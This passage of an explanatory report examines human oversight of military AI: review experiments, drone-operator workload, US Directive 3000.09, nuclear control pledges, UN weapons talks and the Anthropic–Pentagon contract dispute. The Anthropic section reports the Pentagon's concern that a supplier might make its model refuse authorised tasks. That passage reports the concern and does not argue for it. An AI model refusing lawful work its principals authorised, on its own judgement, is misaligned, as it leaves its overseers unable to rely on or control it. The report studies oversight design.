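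A person and a program working together can outperform either one alone only if they make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is right. Nellis Air Force Base reports that in a US Air Force planning experiment, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans that people took about 19 minutes to make. If reviewers judged plans no better than they made them, their changes could do more harm than good. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the published results do not include how well people and software performed together. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests, so human review is still worthwhile if people can find such errors.

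### Showing reasons, uncertainty and sources

Explaining the software's reasoning may not help people catch its errors. In the Australian experiment, showing the reasoning raised the students' acceptance of correct advice from about 86 to 91 per cent, but their rejection of wrong advice hardly changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. The display contained the information they needed to find mistakes such as a missing weather effect, but it apparently persuaded them more than it helped them check the advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that such displays usually help people use advice accurately, though some studies found no benefit or more agreement with wrong advice.

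Tatasciore and colleagues also told about half the students whether the software was "highly" (90 per cent) or "somewhat" (60 per cent) confident. These students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent when it was highly confident. They also rejected more correct advice when confidence was low, so the labels brought no overall improvement. Confidence scores could therefore do harm in a warning network, where the most dangerous false alarm is one the software reports with high confidence.

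Links to sources might work better because they let a reviewer check evidence the software did not write, as officials did when they found the error about the Chinese ship.

### Second sources and planted errors

Requiring a second source before approval makes the reviewer look at something other than the recommendation. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the software's output independently and think critically about it. The NORAD false alarms support this, because officers exposed the errors by looking at direct sensor data.

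If a reviewer catches 20 per cent of 50 errors, 40 remain. A second, independent check that catches 70 per cent of those would leave 12. If the second check relies on the same faulty data and catches only 10 per cent, 36 remain.

Supervisors could also mix deliberate errors into real work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted errors would at least measure vigilance, though none of the military experiments described here tests whether they improve it. A precise measurement requires a large sample. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. With 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 64 to 76 per cent.

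Testers who plant errors to check supervisors can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. They must also never let the false data reach anyone who might act on them, as happened with NORAD's test data in 1979.

### Limits on drones and pauses

If one person supervises too many drones, requests for decisions will form a queue. Suppose each drone asks for a decision every two minutes on average, and each decision takes an average of 15 seconds. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary widely, a standard formula gives the average wait:

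**average wait = decision time × share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy)**

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for a decision to start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 6 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 7 | 87.5% | 1 minute 45 seconds |

With eight drones, the operator would have no spare time and the queue of requests would keep growing. Long before that point, the operator may start approving them faster just to clear the queue. The right limit depends on the task and would be lower for someone who is also flying an aircraft. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot supervising drones in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft that the AI had wrongly listed as a target. No published trial described here establishes a safe number of drones per person.

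Software can also make people pause and think before it gives advice, or give advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues point to an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. In military tasks, having people answer first is not enough. Participants in the drone simulation committed to an answer before they heard the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. A pause is more useful if the person can spend it examining evidence, but it may be impossible when an operator has three seconds to approve each shot.

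### Rehearsed refusal and logs

Exercises can include wrong recommendations that staff are supposed to reject, so that refusing becomes a normal part of the job. This would directly address the fear of blame, especially if instructors praised well-reasoned refusals that turned out to be mistaken. The evidence is indirect, since the West Point study suggests that military education may help but did not test any particular exercise. Exercises should also include surprising but correct advice, or they may only teach staff to refuse more often.

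Annett and Giordano recommend decision logs that auditors can examine and compulsory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, but they don't test either measure. A log can record how long a reviewer spent on each target, which sources they opened and how often they refused, though it cannot stop a wrong strike by itself. Commanders could then see whether reviewers were approving targets in a few seconds, and compare approvals with what investigators later found on the ground. Reviewers would have one more reason to approve targets if commanders also used the logs to criticise them for refusing too often.

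## Laws, directives and international commitments on human control

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies to every weapon. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A commander has the same duties whether a target list comes from software or from human analysts. But the law does not specify how long a person must spend reviewing a target or what evidence they must see.

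Most states have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that requires them to check whether a new weapon would break the law. The United States has not joined, but Pentagon rules require legal reviews of US weapons. Commitments specifically about human control have less force. A few are national laws, but most are internal orders that a defence ministry can rewrite or political statements that no court can enforce.

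### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the department and the armed forces. The defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

Under the directive, weapons with autonomous functions must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let software select the individual targets.

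The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the original 2012 version, which did not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop." The 2023 version keeps the same standard.

It does set other conditions. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

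The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, it has to go through both reviews again.

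Many weapons are exempt from these reviews. The table applies the rules to hypothetical US uses of systems like those described earlier:

| Use | Probable category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An Altius drone attacks a vehicle its operator selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| A supervised Patriot battery automatically defends a staffed base against a missile salvo | Local defence against a fast or massed attack | No |
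| A drone finds a radar and jams it without damaging it | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| A drone like Sweden's ALMA chooses which vehicle to bomb | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Maven recommends a target | Not a weapon system | Outside the directive |

The local-defence exemption covers staffed installations, crewed vehicles and ships, and deployed drones. Golden Dome may not qualify, because it would defend whole cities. The exemption also applies only when the target is equipment, so a supervised weapon that selects people as targets would still need the full review.

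The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits. The directive therefore sets out how to approve autonomous weapons as much as it restricts them.

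Maven and most other decision-support software fall outside the directive because they don't fire anything. The law of war still applies to the strikes they help plan, and the Pentagon's AI principles require the software to be traceable and reliable. Neither sets a minimum standard for how a person reviews a recommendation. The same recognition model could fall under the directive when it is built into a drone's warhead but not when an analyst uses it on a screen, although its mistakes can lead to a strike in both cases.

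### Whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to make it and requires a review every year. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could meet that requirement by following lawful orders, without a person approving each target. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI systems in the field should be controllable and preserve clear lines of accountability.

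Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had asked for a revision in May. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him telling senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst had asked him whether the rules could keep up with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation whose budget would grow from $225 million to $55 billion in one year under the administration's request. Michael expected the policy to change more often, with different rules for different levels of risk. His examples were weapons that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space.

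Different rules could make sense, because a mistaken shot at a mine does less harm than a mistaken shot at a car, but frequent changes would make it harder for troops and outsiders to know which rule applies. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as still pending and recommended clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. It is unclear whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the September deadline.

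The US military had already approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

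A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply is compatible with the chapter if the official meant current practice and the chapter describes the future. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The doctrine matters for decision support because it covers the steps before a weapon fires, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

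### The AI strategy and the testing offices

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 prioritises speed. It directs contracting staff to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts and to seek models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by law, including some on testing and certification. According to the strategy, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

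This reasoning is strongest for tools whose mistakes staff can correct, such as software that drafts routine documents. It is weaker for weapons, because one that selects the wrong target can kill someone before anyone notices the mistake.

In May 2025, Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work duplicated testing elsewhere and that the cut would save money. Under Directive 3000.09, this office approves test plans and judges whether weapons under its oversight have met the standards. The smaller staff now has to do this work while the Pentagon plans to buy far more autonomous systems.

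In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and AI Office under Michael. He therefore helps to approve autonomous weapons before development and also runs the office responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces. This could improve the reviews, because his staff understand the technology, but it also gives him a reason to approve systems quickly. The policy chief and the vice chairman can still refuse approval.

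### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress lets the Pentagon set the main standard but requires some reporting. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act also requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The US House passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026. The bill would create a programme to track and fix AI faults across the Pentagon, from development to operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme could collect the failure data now missing for drone fleets. The bill would also abolish the Space Development Agency, which is buying the low-orbit missile-warning satellites. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and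 autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026).

The full Senate did not begin its debate because a motion to do so failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats had objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still had to compare the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

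The midterm elections have made the outcome harder to predict. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and in mid-November the current Congress still had to negotiate a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill and the defence budget to be settled together (Defense Daily's *Kaine*). If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again. None of the bill's AI provisions was law at the start of December.

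The Pentagon is preparing its planned Autonomous Warfare Command without waiting for the bill. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the team in charge had issued a memo at the end of November setting near-term deadlines.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have made more explicit promises about human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. However, a promise about a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons does not necessarily cover the warning before it or the launch after it.

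In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review made a similar commitment later that year. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI also promised to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 set out a narrower principle, which requires human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

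| Text | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Warning, decision and launch |
| US, British and French paper | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning, decision and launch |
| British policy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | The political decision; other steps are less clear |
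| US defence act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Launch |
| Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |

The first two texts are the most relevant to early warning because they include the word "informing". They would rule out a network in which software alone assessed an attack and reported to the president that it was real. The Biden–Xi statement would not rule out such a network, as long as a person then decided whether to use nuclear weapons. Its wording also does not forbid software from carrying out that person's order. Jack Shanahan describes the agreement more broadly than the White House's summary does, saying that AI must not replace people in authorising or carrying out a launch.

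The defence act is the only law among the five, but it is a statement of policy. It states that AI "should not" compromise the principle of human action and sets no penalty if it does. It also covers checking messages from commanders, which is useful because a false or altered message could cause a launch, just as a false warning could. Only Congress can repeal the act, while a later president can replace the posture review without Congress.

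These promises still allow a large role for AI. Software could filter satellite data, estimate missile paths and rank the president's options while a person formally approved each step. Experiments on supervision give mixed results on whether that person would catch an error.

Russia did not take part in the Western paper or the US–Chinese statement. Its published nuclear policy reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which gives some assurance about who decides. The policy does not mention AI, so it gives no assurance about the software behind the warning. The former officers' accounts of Perimeter suggest that a Russian president could also delegate the launch decision in advance.

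In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems and says they should not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. In the committee vote, 115 states supported the resolution, 44 abstained and 8 opposed it, including the United States and Russia. The US defence act already contained a similar principle, so the American vote does not show that Washington wants to automate a launch. But it does show how hard it would be to turn national promises into a common rule.

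### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind people. The treaty has no protocol on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a final report with elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). All the states in the group could accept the report because it left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. It therefore created no new duties.

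An earlier draft from 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" makes this stricter than the US directive, which requires only judgment. A commander who sends a drone to search an area for tanks has used judgment, but has little control if nobody can recall the drone. Governments could still argue that very little control is "context-appropriate" during a missile attack or under jamming.

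Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty.

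The UN talks on autonomous weapons ran through the night and ended on the morning of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Citing The Guardian, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits by drawing out the proceedings, and that the United States did not support binding rules. Ukraine, which uses autonomous drones against Russia, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol.

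The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form. The result could be a binding protocol, a non-binding code or no agreement. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts' work could lead to a treaty, but any state that opposed one in November can do so again in 2028.

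In October, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. States that want a treaty could stop waiting for consensus and negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would probably be faster and produce stricter rules. However, the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and a treaty without them would leave out some of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

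Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law was written for human decisions. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Russia has long maintained in the talks that existing law is sufficient. Opponents can also argue on practical grounds that a state that obeyed a ban would give up drones that keep working under jamming, while an enemy might cheat without being caught.

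### NATO and China

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They require lawful use, clear human responsibility, "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Like the US standard, they leave "appropriate" undefined. They also apply to decision-support software, which Directive 3000.09 mostly excludes. No treaty makes them binding, so each member state decides how to follow them.

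China has called for human control over weapons, but the ban it has proposed is narrow. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects, and can learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, almost no existing weapon would qualify, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China could then support such a treaty without giving up most of the autonomous weapons it might want.

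### Anthropic's limits on military use

The best-known dispute over human control in 2026 concerned a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, dating from July 2025. Anthropic's Claude models ran on classified networks, but the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". When Anthropic refused, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove it from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk.

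Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that current AI models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepts that the military must make operational decisions and describes the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. The company argues that the government punished it for stating its views publicly.

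The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. Such a refusal could be dangerous in combat, and voters cannot remove a company's executives as they can a president. However, the Pentagon could have bought another model without applying a label that also stops its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

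The weapons clause would have had little immediate effect if, as the Pentagon official said in June, the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It would have mattered more later, because the revised targeting doctrine describes a possible future need for completely autonomous systems. The clause was also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons after a review, so the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits.

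Two courts reached different results because they applied different laws, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a supplier's open enforcement of its limits count? | No | Yes, because it can "manipulate" how a product works |
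| Ruling | Set aside the designation under that law | Upheld the designation by 2 votes to 1 |

The majority in Washington, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim.

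Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* also quotes Judge Rita Lin in California, who found that the government wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Its reasoning could also affect other suppliers, because most AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. If such training "manipulates" the product whatever the motive, the Pentagon might apply the same label to another company. Neither court ruled on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough to control one.

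On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

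Other companies now have less room to bargain. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Suppliers' conditions are therefore no longer a reliable check on US military AI.

### Which commitments an outsider could verify

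Human control is much harder for arms-control inspectors to check than the number of missiles or the size of launchers, because it depends on software settings and on what people do during an operation.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The published text | Which weapons passed, failed or skipped the reviews |
| Nuclear promises | The wording | How warning and launch systems work |
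| A possible ban on autonomous weapons | Radios and software in recovered wreckage | The settings used in most attacks |
| NATO's principles | Published policies and some exercises | How staff review targets in a war |

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons are the hardest to check. A government that let foreign inspectors examine its command system might show them how to disable it. The Soviet Perimeter system had been in service for about eight years before Bruce Blair described it publicly, so other countries might not have known if it had been made fully automatic. The promises may still hold, because leaders have their own reasons to keep control of a nuclear launch, but rivals have to rely on those reasons and on their own spies.

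Drone wreckage can provide evidence about human control. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no external communication system, so nobody could have approved their targets after launch. Investigators would still need the drone's memory or mission plan to learn whether an operator had chosen the target beforehand. If a recovered drone has a working radio, that does not show that anyone used it to approve the attack. A rule that every attack drone must carry a control link would therefore be easier to verify than a rule requiring meaningful human control.

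Logs could fill part of the gap. Suppose a military breaks its own review rule in 5 per cent of strikes, and an auditor examines the complete logs of 60 strikes chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is:

**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%**

A small sample of these records would be enough, so the main obstacle is getting access to them. Governments are unlikely to show them to a rival, but they could let their own parliaments or auditors see them in secret. The US Congress already receives an annual report on autonomous weapons, but it does not cover Maven's recommendations. An auditor would also have to confirm that the military had not altered the records, and that the person who pressed "approve" had examined the evidence first.
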